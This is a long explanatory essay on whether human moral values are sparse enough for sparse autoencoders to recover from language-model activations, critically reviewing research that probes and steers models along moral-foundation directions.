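# Are human values sparse enough for dictionary methods to find them?

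## How sparse dictionaries work, and three ways a value could be sparse

Dictionary methods describe the internal state of a neural network as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. Researchers apply them mostly to large language models, the networks behind chatbots, and most often use a tool called a sparse autoencoder. Items on the list often match things that people have words for, such as a famous bridge, the Arabic script, or a bug in a piece of code. Concepts such as harm, fairness, loyalty and cruelty are harder to match to items because they are broad and come in degrees, and what counts as an instance depends a good deal on the circumstances. Whether a list of separate items can capture them is an open question, and it matters to anyone who hopes to find a model's moral concepts by looking inside it.

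### Activations, directions, probes and steering

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, often thousands long, called the activation or hidden state. One can picture an activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction is another arrow in the same space. If the direction has length one, its dot product with the activation is how far the activation extends along it. The dot product is computed by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

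Most work in this area assumes that concepts correspond to directions, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) expresses this as a sum. If several concepts are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, and their directions are W₁, W₂ and so on, then the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. In word vectors, for example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Only the step from concepts to activation has to be linear. Working out from a text whether a concept is present can be arbitrarily complicated, so a direction for cruelty would not make cruelty simple to recognise.

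*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all the concepts a network uses are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the circle in which some language models lay out the days of the week. The weak version has a lot of support, including results for sentiment, truthfulness and political leaning, but each result covers one concept in one model, at particular layers and on particular data. Results also depend on which concept researchers look for. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, a linear classifier told black pieces from white with 62–75% accuracy, but told "my" pieces from "yours" with 99% accuracy. A failed search for a "fairness" direction could likewise mean that the researcher looked for the wrong concept.

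Researchers use directions for probing and steering. A probe is a simple classifier that they train on labelled activations, say from cruel and harmless stories, to detect a concept. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see whether its output changes. One way to get a direction for either purpose, which takes little compute, is to subtract the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

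Accurate probing and successful steering don't establish that a model relies on a direction when it runs without intervention. Probing shows that the information is present, and steering shows that changing the activations along that direction has an effect. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an edit changed a model's answer through a route that was unused before the edit. Half of the edited direction tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, while the other half could affect the output but was normally dormant.

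### Superposition

A single neuron, one entry in the list of numbers, often doesn't correspond to a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Superposition is one proposed explanation. A space of 500 dimensions can hold only 500 directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The hypothesis is that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them slightly overlapping directions. This overlap causes interference, meaning that when one concept is present, the concepts that overlap with it look faintly present too.

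Whether a network can tolerate this interference depends on how rarely the concepts occur. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five made-up concepts into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all five were usually present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. As the concepts became rarer, such networks represented more of them, at first as pairs pointing in opposite directions and later in other arrangements. Rare concepts seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere, and a network can filter out the little noise that remains.

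*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a layer can hold an exponential number of concepts while still letting the next layer read each one linearly. The proof shows what is possible, but researchers dispute how much superposition large models actually contain.

### The sparse autoencoder

If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a very large set, one might recover those directions from many activations, without any labels. This problem is called sparse dictionary learning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that solves it approximately.

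It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for each feature i, where a feature is one item of the dictionary:

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here w_i is a list of weights and b_i a single number, the bias. Anything that comes out negative becomes zero, and the feature is then inactive. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of the features' directions d_i, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant list c:

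$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss small, on average over many activations. With directions of length one, the classic loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight.

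In a toy example, activations have three entries and the dictionary has five features. The model has just read a sentence about a man who broke his word and hurt someone, and the activation is (3, 1, 2). To keep the arithmetic short, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and c is zero.

| Feature | Direction | Dot product with (3, 1, 2) | Bias | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harm | (1, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
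| promise | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| medicine | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 1.0 | −1.2 | 0 |
| cooking | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| weather | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Two features are active, and the rebuilt activation is 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2.2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 1.32, 1.76). It misses the original by 0.32 in the second entry and 0.24 in the third, a squared error of 0.16. The medicine row is an example of interference. Its direction overlaps with the harm direction, so a sentence that doesn't mention medicine still gives it a dot product of 1.0, which the negative bias removes.

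With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 5.2 = 0.52 and the loss is 0.68. If we add a sixth feature, "regret", along (0, −0.8, 0.6), a strength of 0.4 would remove the error and add 0.04 to the penalty, lowering the loss to 0.56. With λ at 1, the same addition would raise the loss from 5.36 to 5.6, so training would tend to leave regret off. Whether the description of this sentence includes regret therefore depends partly on the λ the researcher chose.

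The L1 penalty is known to shrink feature strengths as a side effect. In the example, reporting 2.95 for harm instead of 3 would lower the loss slightly. Newer designs avoid this. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the K strongest features on each input (K = 2 would give the same two features here). BatchTopK spreads a feature budget across a batch of inputs, so a complicated token can use more features than a comma. JumpReLU learns a threshold below which a feature stays at zero.

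Two numbers describe a dictionary of any design. Its size is the number of features it contains, and its L0 is the average number active on one input. Training with the wrong L0 can produce incorrect features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations out of 50 known concepts, with 11 present on average, and trained a sparse autoencoder with an L0 of 5. It learned features that blended concepts which tend to occur together. The blended dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0, so a low loss doesn't guarantee correct features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think that most dictionaries in common use have too low an L0. Harm and blame often occur together, so a feature labelled "harm" in such a dictionary may well include some blame.

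*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each encoder design carries an assumption about how concepts lie in the space. The encoder above and JumpReLU suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest, while TopK suits concepts that all take up the same number of dimensions. In the paper's experiments, the autoencoders missed concepts that didn't fit these assumptions. So a value may be absent from one dictionary because of that dictionary's design.

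### The first dictionaries, 2023 and 2024

Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied a one-layer language model whose main layer had 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations and looked most closely at one with 4,096. One of its features responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. A co-author scored features and neurons, without knowing which was which, on how well a single explanation fitted each one. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for features, on a scale where anything above 8 looked quite interpretable. Replacing the real activations with the dictionary's reconstructions preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text. In larger dictionaries, broad features tended to be replaced by several narrower ones, which is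 called feature splitting.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) showed that dictionary methods can work on more than toy models. It described dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial chatbot model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. Many features responded to the same thing in several languages and in images. When the researchers held the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

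Some features came closer to values. These included features for sycophantic praise, secrecy and deception, and a general feature for harm, which contributed more than any other to the model's use of the word "cannot" when a user asked how to make methamphetamine. Coverage was incomplete, though. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. They estimate that a dictionary needs roughly a billion working features before it has one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Until then, a combination of broader features can still represent the concept. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City.

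The literature has grown quickly since. Lamsiyah and colleagues review 138 studies, and their main complaint is that researchers conflate four achievements: recovering the structure actually present in the activations, correctly describing what a feature responds to, showing that the model computes with it, and putting it to practical use. A feature can be useful for steering even when its interpretation is wrong.

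Human values are also easily confused with a model's representations of values and with the model's own dispositions. Surveys, experiments on human subjects and moral philosophy address what people value. Studying how a model represents talk about values means examining its activations when it reads or writes such talk, while studying what it is disposed to do means examining its conduct. Templeton and colleagues warn against conflating these: a model can know about lies, or be able to lie, without lying to anyone. When they forced a feature for hatred and slurs to twenty times its maximum activation, the model alternated between racist abuse and disgust at what it had written, which is poor evidence of how it behaves without such intervention. A model that reliably condemns cruelty needs a concept of cruelty as much as a cruel one does. Human values might also be structured differently from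 a model's representations of them. They might come down to a handful of basic concerns while a model, having learned from billions of sentences, represents them in thousands of pieces.

### What "values are sparse" can mean

The claim that values are sparse can mean three things. The first, *few at once*, is that few value features are active on any one input. For example, a sentence about a stolen bicycle involves property and perhaps harm, but leaves loyalty and sanctity at zero. The second, *short list*, is that a small number of features covers all values. The third, *few causes*, is that few features cause any one judgement, so switching off two or three of them would change the verdict. L0, counted over the value features alone, bears on *few at once*, and the number of value features in the dictionary bears on *short list*. Testing *few causes* requires an intervention.

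Each kind of sparsity can be present without the others. For example, a model could have ten thousand narrow value features, for queue-jumping, cruelty to a pet, a broken promise to a child and so on, with only two active on a typical sentence. But its verdict could also shift a little with each of several hundred features for age, kinship, intention and tone, with no handful of them determining it. In that case, *few at once* is true, but *short list* and *few causes* are false.

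Another model might have only thirty value features, all active to some degree on every sentence, and average them equally to reach a verdict. Of the three claims, only *short list* would be true of this model.

In an example of *few causes* alone, a news report of a fatal crash activates several hundred of the ten thousand features, including those for grief, duty, negligence, youth and the courage of a bystander, but the verdict on the driver depends on only one, the feature for recklessness.

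There is a real example of this last case, though not from ethics. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence to complete about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features that did most to produce "Sacramento" included one for California and one for the Los Angeles Lakers, which ranked only 97th and 70th by activity. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. The researchers admit that the example is somewhat hand-picked, but it is enough to show that the most active features are not necessarily the ones that cause the output.

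The large number of human values, which people sometimes cite as an argument against sparsity, counts against sparsity in the *short list* sense but not in the *few at once* sense. For example, Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had about 12 million features that ever fired, but the average token activated fewer than one in 40,000 of them.

The two claims can even conflict. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and might save effort by coining the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree standing alone, that person then needs both "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", which cancels the saving. The paper proves a precise version of this. Suppose that a sparse dictionary reconstructs every activation perfectly, needs at most K features for any one of them, and has features that occur in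 a sufficiently rich range of combinations. Then any smaller dictionary that also reconstructs every activation perfectly must use at least 2K features on some input. Trained autoencoders never reconstruct perfectly, and whether value concepts have such basic units is the question in dispute. But if they do, a researcher who insists on a very short list of values should expect to need more of them per sentence.

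A feature or direction is *dense* if it is active, to some degree, on a large share of inputs. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) sets the threshold at a tenth of inputs. A dense feature is not necessarily a training failure, since the paper identifies a function for some of them. In one model's last layer, for example, about a fifth of the dense features raise or lower the chances of next words that begin with a particular letter.

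A concept is *distributed* when it spreads over many features, none of which stands for it alone. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, considers a network with one neuron for each pairing of shape and colour, such as red circle, red square and blue circle. A probe for "red" would work perfectly by adding up the red neurons, even though the network has no unit for red. Similarly, a dictionary might have features for cruelty to animals, to prisoners and to younger siblings, but none for cruelty in general. Each feature would be rare, so none would be dense and *few at once* would hold, even though the concept was distributed. The opposite case is a single feature for how approving a passage is, which would be dense but not distributed. A probe could succeed in either case, so its success does not show which one holds.

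### Four views of how values are structured

Moral psychologists, philosophers and interpretability researchers have given reasons for four different expectations. The first is that values are built from separable parts, such as care, loyalty and fairness, which a good dictionary should find one by one. The second is that a few broad dimensions account for most of what people value, so a small set of dense directions describes values most naturally. The third is that values form a continuous circle, in which neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict, so any division into separate items is partly arbitrary. The fourth, and the least hopeful for dictionary methods, is that value concepts follow no fixed pattern of features, because a consideration that makes one act cruel can make another act kind.

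## The view that values are built from separable parts

If morality consists of separate parts, such as concerns about suffering and loyalty, that is a fairly direct reason to expect a dictionary to find them. People write about these concerns in different words and situations. A model predicts text better if it distinguishes them, because a story about a betrayal continues differently from a story about an injury. Most text involves none of these concerns, and a network can store rare concepts in superposition with little interference between them. Sparse autoencoders are designed to recover directions stored this way.

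Moral psychology supports only the premise of this argument, that morality has separate parts. The later steps, about text and networks, can fail even if the premise is true. For example, people might have distinct concerns about loyalty and authority but write about them in such similar contexts that a model gains little by separating them. Psychologists also disagree about what the parts are, and their accounts lead to different expectations about what dictionary methods would find.

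### Moral Foundations Theory

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph and Jesse Graham proposed that human morality grows out of a few innate modules, which they call foundations. They began with care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and later added liberty. Each foundation covers both a virtue and its violation, so care includes our reaction to cruelty. They think each foundation evolved in response to a different problem, which for sanctity was avoiding disease. Haidt compares the foundations to taste receptors, because everyone has the same few, but cultures develop very different moralities from them, just as they develop different cuisines.

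Much of the evidence comes from questionnaires. People rate how relevant certain considerations, such as whether someone suffered or betrayed a group, are to deciding whether something is wrong. They also rate how far they agree with moral statements. Researchers look for factors, which are groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together across people. For example, the loyalty questions form a factor if people who mind one kind of disloyalty tend to mind the other kinds too, whatever they think about suffering.

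The results only partly support separate foundations. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies often recover several factors, but that these factors correlate. A recent version of the questionnaire also splits fairness into equality and proportionality (giving people what they have earned). Moral Foundations Theory traditionally groups care and fairness as "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as "binding" foundations, which hold communities together. This grouping doesn't hold in every culture. In brain imaging, the foundations activate overlapping regions, although a classifier can still tell their patterns apart. Some psychologists reject the whole list and trace all moral judgement to perceived harm.

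Factors are also different from features because they describe variation between people. If everyone condemned torture equally strongly, answers to a question about torture wouldn't vary and no factor would reflect them, but a language model would still have to represent the concept. Conversely, loyalty and authority could merge into one factor because the same people care about both, even if they can all tell betraying a friend from disobeying a judge. So we can't infer the number of value features from the number of factors, even if the questionnaires are as good as their designers hope.

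With that caveat, we would expect a dictionary to have five or six broad value features, or about twice as many if virtues and violations get separate ones. A loyalty feature would be active on text about treason, a football fan who changes sides, or someone who informs on a sibling. Values would then be sparse in the *short list* sense, and also in the *few at once* sense, because most sentences involve at most one or two foundations. The correlations are a practical problem, though, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's blended features came from concepts that tend to occur together, and loyalty and authority are obvious candidates for blending.

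### Morality as cooperation

Some critics of Moral Foundations Theory agree that morality has parts but think the theory lists the wrong ones. According to the theory of morality as cooperation, moral rules solve recurring problems of living together. Its proponents use game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's outcome depends on what others do, to work out how many such problems there are. They arrive at seven domains: helping family, loyalty to one's group, returning favours, heroism, deference, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting what others already possess. Heroism and deference are a pair because a contest can end without a fight if one side displays its strength and the other yields.

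This list includes property, which has no foundation of its own in Moral Foundations Theory, but not sanctity. Behavioral Scientist's *What's Wrong with Moral Foundations Theory* defends leaving out sanctity because, it says, avoiding germs is no more a problem of cooperation than avoiding predators. It also argues that Moral Foundations Theory misses some domains and merges others because it started without a theory of what morality is for.

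Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa (2019), in *Mapping Morality with a Compass*, tested the seven domains with a new questionnaire. Over four studies, their results supported the seven-factor model but not the five-factor model of the older moral foundations questionnaire. However, *Validation of Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire in Turkey* points out that only one half of the new questionnaire, on which considerations are relevant, fitted the original data well. The half on moral judgements and the full questionnaire fitted less well. One possible reason is that people distinguish the seven considerations but mix them when they reach a verdict. A language model could do the same, and a dictionary might then contain seven clean features, none of which governs the model's judgements.

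The theory also specifies how the parts combine. In *Moral Molecules* (2022), Curry, Alfano, Brandt and Pelican treat the seven domains as elements and more complex values as compounds of them. Filial piety, for example, combines family with deference. Seven elements give 21 possible pairs, so a dictionary with seven features could represent many compound values by activating two features at a time. It might equally have a separate feature for filial piety, for the same reason that Peng and colleagues' pedestrian might coin a word for a tree by a sidewalk. Finding a feature for a compound value therefore wouldn't refute the theory, but finding that family and deference never had their own features would count against applying it to models.

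### Moral grammar

In *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), the legal scholar John Mikhail compares the parts of moral judgement to rules of grammar. Speakers can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, using rules they couldn't state, and Mikhail thinks we judge actions in much the same way. Marc Hauser's *Moral Minds* (2006) brought the idea to a wider public.

The usual evidence is a pair of stories about a runaway train that is about to kill five people. In one, a bystander can turn the train onto a side track, where it will kill one person, and most people find this permissible. In the other, the only way to stop the train is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people find this wrong, although both actions would kill one person to save five.

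In Mikhail's explanation, the mind first works out the order of events and what causes what. It then marks some effects as bad, such as a death, and separates what the agent intends, as an end or as a means, from what the agent merely foresees. It also checks whether any part of the action matches a prohibited type, such as battery, which is roughly intentional physical contact without consent. Finally, it applies rules, one of which permits an otherwise forbidden act if the harm is only a side effect, the good outweighs it and no better option exists. Turning the train passes this test, but the push fails because it is battery and uses the man's body as the means of saving the others.

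On this account, a moral judgement is computed from parts that are mostly not values themselves, so we should expect features for intention, causation, consent, contact and death. Values could be sparse in the *few causes* sense, since changing one part, such as whether the man consented, can reverse the verdict. The absence of a "cruelty" feature would not be evidence against the account.

Moral grammar is a bigger problem for dictionary methods than it seems, though, because the order of its parts matters and a sum of features doesn't record order. Both train stories contain an intentional act, a death and five rescues. A list of active features that included only "act", "death" and "rescue" would be the same for both, even though the death is a means to the rescues in only one of them. To distinguish the stories, the dictionary would need a further feature for "harm used as a means". A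 network might well compute such a feature, but someone who believed in moral grammar would then have to expect a feature for each morally important relation as well as for the parts.

The three accounts differ even on a simple case. Suppose an officer sells the enemy the position of his brother's unit, knowing that the soldiers there will die.

| Account | Features one would expect to be active |
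|---|---|
| Moral Foundations Theory | loyalty, care, perhaps authority |
| Morality as cooperation | family, group loyalty |
| Moral grammar | intentional act, deaths that the agent foresees, deaths as a side effect of getting paid |

### Looking for the foundations inside models

Yu and colleagues ran the most extensive test of the first row, on 14 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Seven were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other seven were versions of the same models trained further to follow instructions.

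To find a direction for each foundation, they started from an existing set of moral vignettes, which are one-sentence descriptions of scenes such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. A language model wrote more in the same style, bringing the total to about 200 for each of the five foundations, plus about 200 social-norm vignettes, which describe breaches of convention that aren't immoral. Experts reviewed the additions, and 39 participants rated the old and new vignettes as about equally wrong (3.45 and 3.31 on a five-point scale). At each layer, a foundation's direction is the average activation at the last token of its vignettes minus the same average for the social-norm vignettes, scaled to length one.

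The vignettes are short and uniform, so the direction might only work on similar text. To test this, Yu and colleagues applied it to Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled with moral foundations. They kept posts with a single, high-confidence label and scored each post by how far its activation extended along the direction. They then compared posts about the foundation with a baseline of non-moral posts. They measured separation as the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's distribution, divided by the typical spread within a group.

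In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, the posts about the foundation scored higher, with separations from 0.16 to 0.71. Base models have had no training in how to behave, so Yu and colleagues conclude that models learn the foundations from predicting text. Further training strengthened some directions and weakened others. For instance, care became more separable in Llama-3.1-8B, while all five foundations became less separable in Qwen2.5-7B.

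These separations are consistent but small. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, the curves would overlap by about 72% at a separation of 0.71 and by about 94% at 0.16. Yu and colleagues also report the AUC, which is the probability that a random post about the foundation scores higher than a random baseline post. All 35 results exceed 0.55, which is only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The median across base models was 0.61 for authority, the easiest foundation to separate, and 0.56 for loyalty, the hardest.

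Even these numbers are probably somewhat too high. For each model and foundation, Yu and colleagues report the layer with the largest separation, which they chose using the same Reddit posts and only from layers where the direction pointed the right way. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, it pointed the wrong way in a third of layers on average. But the test is also hard, because a forum post is much messier than a vignette and its last token may carry little information about the post as a whole. Directions from invented one-liners still transfer to Reddit to some degree, which is some evidence for the foundations.

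A direction that separates loyalty from breaches of convention might still represent morality in general. To test whether the foundations are separate from each other, Yu and colleagues compared them in pairs. Sanctity was distinct from the others in 12 of the 14 models, and care was usually distinct too. But loyalty and authority nearly coincided in every model, with separations between 0.06 and 0.27. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, which contradicts the traditional grouping. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) also found no sign of that grouping, but six foundations can be split into two equal groups in only ten ways, too few for a statistically significant result.

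So the models' geometry looks more like three clusters (care, sanctity, and a group of fairness, loyalty and authority) than five foundations. Yu and colleagues attribute the last cluster to training that rewards compliance, and they warn against reading it as a test of the theory of human morality. That caution seems right, but it also applies to their conclusion that the separate directions support theories on which human morality has several irreducible parts. A model could separate care from sanctity because people use different vocabularies to write about injuries and religion.

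### From directions to features

The directions above are averages computed without a sparse autoencoder. To connect them to a dictionary, Yu and colleagues used existing sparse autoencoders for four of the models. The dictionaries for Llama and Qwen2.5 had about 131,000 features, and the one for Qwen3 had 32,768. For each foundation and layer, they picked the ten features whose directions had the highest cosine similarity to the foundation's direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles.

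They then ran 50,000 web documents through the models and collected the passages that activated each feature most. GPT-5.1, a language model, described what the passages had in common and assigned a foundation only if the evidence was strong. Three psychologists and two computer science students checked the assignments and corrected about 8% of them.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the dictionary breaks broad foundations into finer parts. In their main example, care in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct divides into physical suffering and emotional distress. The feature they cite for physical suffering fits, because it responds to graphic descriptions of suffering and atrocity. But the one they cite for emotional distress appears in their list of features under authority, as "Organizational management systems, methods, and processes". This may just be a wrong feature number in the text, since the list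 also has a care feature for traumatic tragedies and collective suffering, but as written the paper doesn't document the split.

The rest of the list gives a better idea of what the method finds. Among the features for the same model, twelve carry the label authority, ten care, two fairness and two sanctity. Several are what the theory would lead one to hope for, such as a feature for rules that a higher moral or legal norm limits. Many others are topics that happen to lie near a foundation:

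| Foundation assigned | What the feature responds to | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Condemnation of bullying, coercion and abuse | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Care | Low-calorie, nutrient-rich food | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Authority | Mentions of assistants and assistant titles | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Fairness | The strength and quality of evidence in studies | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Sanctity | Christian education for children | Llama-3.1-8B base |

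Yu and colleagues found no feature in any of the four models that they could confidently assign to loyalty. They blame the limited number of documents, and they may be right, because the loyalty direction does separate posts to some degree. Loyalty could also be distributed in the sense of the previous section, with features for treason, team sports and family quarrels but none for loyalty itself. Taking the ten features nearest to an average direction and labeling them one by one is a poor way to distinguish between these explanations.

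### Steering with ten features

Yu and colleagues steered the model by adding a foundation's direction to the activation at the last token of each question from the current moral foundations questionnaire. They scored each answer as the average rating from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability that the model gave to each number. They varied the amount they added from −20% to +20% of the typical length of an activation and measured how steeply the score for that foundation rose.

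Pushing along the averaged direction raised the score almost in proportion to the size of the push in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. A second test used the sum of the ten feature directions instead, scaled to length one. Across the four models with dictionaries, the ten features had at least as strong an effect as the averaged direction in 17 of 20 combinations. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they shifted the scores for loyalty and authority, which the averaged direction had barely changed. On the face of it, this is good evidence that a foundation consists of a few sparse parts that the model uses.

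The trouble is that Yu and colleagues chose the ten features for their similarity to the averaged direction. Suppose that each feature's direction has a cosine similarity of c with the averaged direction, and that the ten have nothing else in common. The cosine similarity of their sum is then

$$\frac{10c}{\sqrt{(10c)^2 + 10(1-c^2)}}$$

If c is 0.2, this comes to 0.54, and if c is 0.3, it comes to 0.71. Ten features that each resemble the averaged direction only slightly can therefore approximate it fairly well when added together, whatever they respond to individually. A feature for healthy food could contribute to the sum, just as a feature for compassion could. So a good approximation doesn't show that the features in it are parts of care.

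This can't be the whole explanation. If the shared component accounted for all of the effect, a copy with a similarity of 0.54 should have about half the effect of the original, but the ten features usually had a larger effect. Yu and colleagues suggest that the averaged direction mixes things that the features separate, so the features capture moral components that the average misses. If so, that favours dictionaries.

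The choice of layers could also produce the gap. Yu and colleagues chose the best layer for each method separately, using the same questionnaire for which they report results. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their capability tests list layer 3 for the averaged direction and layer 16 for the ten features. Activations get longer in later layers, and the push is a percentage of that length, so the same percentage means a bigger push at layer 16. Yu and colleagues avoid this bias when they choose layers, but it can still affect comparisons between methods that use different layers. The ten features also did more harm to one model's general knowledge. At a push of 20% in either direction, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost about 3.4 percentage points on a test with the ten features, compared with at most 0.6 with the averaged direction.

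It is also unclear what the questionnaire scores measure. When Yu and colleagues steer for a foundation, they report the effect on that foundation's score. If steering made the model choose higher numbers in general, all five of these scores would rise, and the method would appear to work for every foundation. To rule this out, the paper would need to show that steering for care doesn't change the sanctity score, and that steering with ten randomly chosen features has a much smaller effect. It doesn't report either comparison for the ten features.

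Yu and colleagues partly address this for the averaged directions. They steered from authority towards care and gave the models a different values questionnaire, on which some scores should rise and others fall. They adjusted the answers for any general preference for high or low numbers. The scores moved in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 cases. A general push towards higher ratings wouldn't explain this, but the cases aren't independent because some scores are sums of others. Answers to a question about political views moved as predicted in only 4 of 14 models. These results make it likely that the averaged directions carry some moral content, but they provide no such evidence for the ten features.

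Steering also doesn't establish what a model does when nobody intervenes. In *Decoded but Unused*, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz studied how models change their verdict when the same event is described in a different moral frame. A linear probe could read the frame from a base model's activations, but the frame had no causal effect on that model's judgement. In the instruction-tuned version, the judgement did depend on the frame, and the alignment between the two was 8.4 times as large as in the base model. The separate foundations that Yu and colleagues found in base models might likewise be information that those models hold but don't use for judging. Testing *few causes* would require switching off the ten features during ordinary moral judgements.

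### Picking features by their labels

Researchers can also identify moral features by looking at when each feature is active, without first computing an averaged direction. Li, Teng and Wang do this in *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* (2026). They count a feature as moral if its activity correlates with the moral dimensions of a labelled collection of texts, and then steer with the features they find, according to *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026). Other researchers have used similar criteria for single neurons, for instance by comparing activity on moral and immoral statements.

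Choosing features by their correlation with labels removes the circularity in the steering comparison, because the chosen features don't have to add up to a direction already known to work. It also comes closer to testing what a feature represents. A feature's direction can be roughly similar to the care direction even if the feature is rarely active on text about care, and its correlation with the labels would reveal this.

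But correlations can also mislead. In a dictionary of 131,000 features, a test with a one in a thousand chance of a false positive would pass about 131 features even if none had anything to do with morality. Stricter thresholds and fresh texts can deal with these false positives, but features that track a topic are harder to rule out. Texts about care mention hospitals more often than other texts do, so a hospital feature will correlate with the care label on fresh texts as well. Steering might not expose the mistake either, because amplifying the hospital feature may well make the model's answers more caring.

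The remedy is to compare texts that differ only in moral content. Yu and colleagues partly did this by including breaches of convention, and Liga and colleagues note that none of the other studies they review compared moral content with another kind of norm. When Liga and colleagues applied stricter controls, the features they had located responded mostly to the word "morally" in the prompt, which suggests that the problem is serious. A convincing cruelty feature would have to be active on cruelty in both a kitchen and a prison, and inactive on a surgeon who causes just as much pain in order to help. Measuring a feature's similarity to an average direction or its correlation with a label doesn't test for this.

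## The view that a few broad dimensions carry most of what we value

The moral foundations correlate with one another, both in questionnaires and in the geometry of language models. This is what we would expect if a few broad dimensions underlay them, and it is awkward for a theory that treats them as separate. Broad dimensions would also help people make choices. Someone who must choose between a loyal act and a fair one has to weigh the two, which is easiest on a common scale, such as how good or bad something is overall. Almost everything people write about has a place on that scale, so a model that predicts text could use it on most tokens. Such a signal would be dense, whereas sparse autoencoders look for signals that are rarely active.

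### Perceived harm as the common scale

Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, claim that moral judgement responds to a single pattern, in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable victim. They introduce the claim with the sentence "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried". The verb is made up, yet readers judge at once that the man did something wrong. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, had earlier called this pair of agent and victim the moral dyad. Harm in this theory is perceived, and it comes in degrees. An act seems worse the more the agent seems able to plan, the more the victim seems able to suffer, and the more clearly the agent caused the suffering. A chief executive who hits a two-year-old scores high on all three, and a toddler who squashes an ant scores low. An immoral act also has to break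 a norm and arouse negative feelings, but on this theory perceived harm separates the immoral from the merely odd or disgusting.

When researchers ask for an example of something morally wrong, more than 90% of people name a harmful act such as murder or abuse. But some psychologists cite "harmless wrongs", such as eating a dog, as evidence for a sanctity foundation that has nothing to do with harm. Schein and Gray answer that the researchers decided these acts were harmless. Participants see a good deal of harm in them, especially when an experiment measures their quick reactions. *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, adds that these experiments used Moral Foundations Theory's own scenarios and definitions. On this account the foundations are like genres of music, useful names for varieties of value that don't correspond to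 separate mechanisms.

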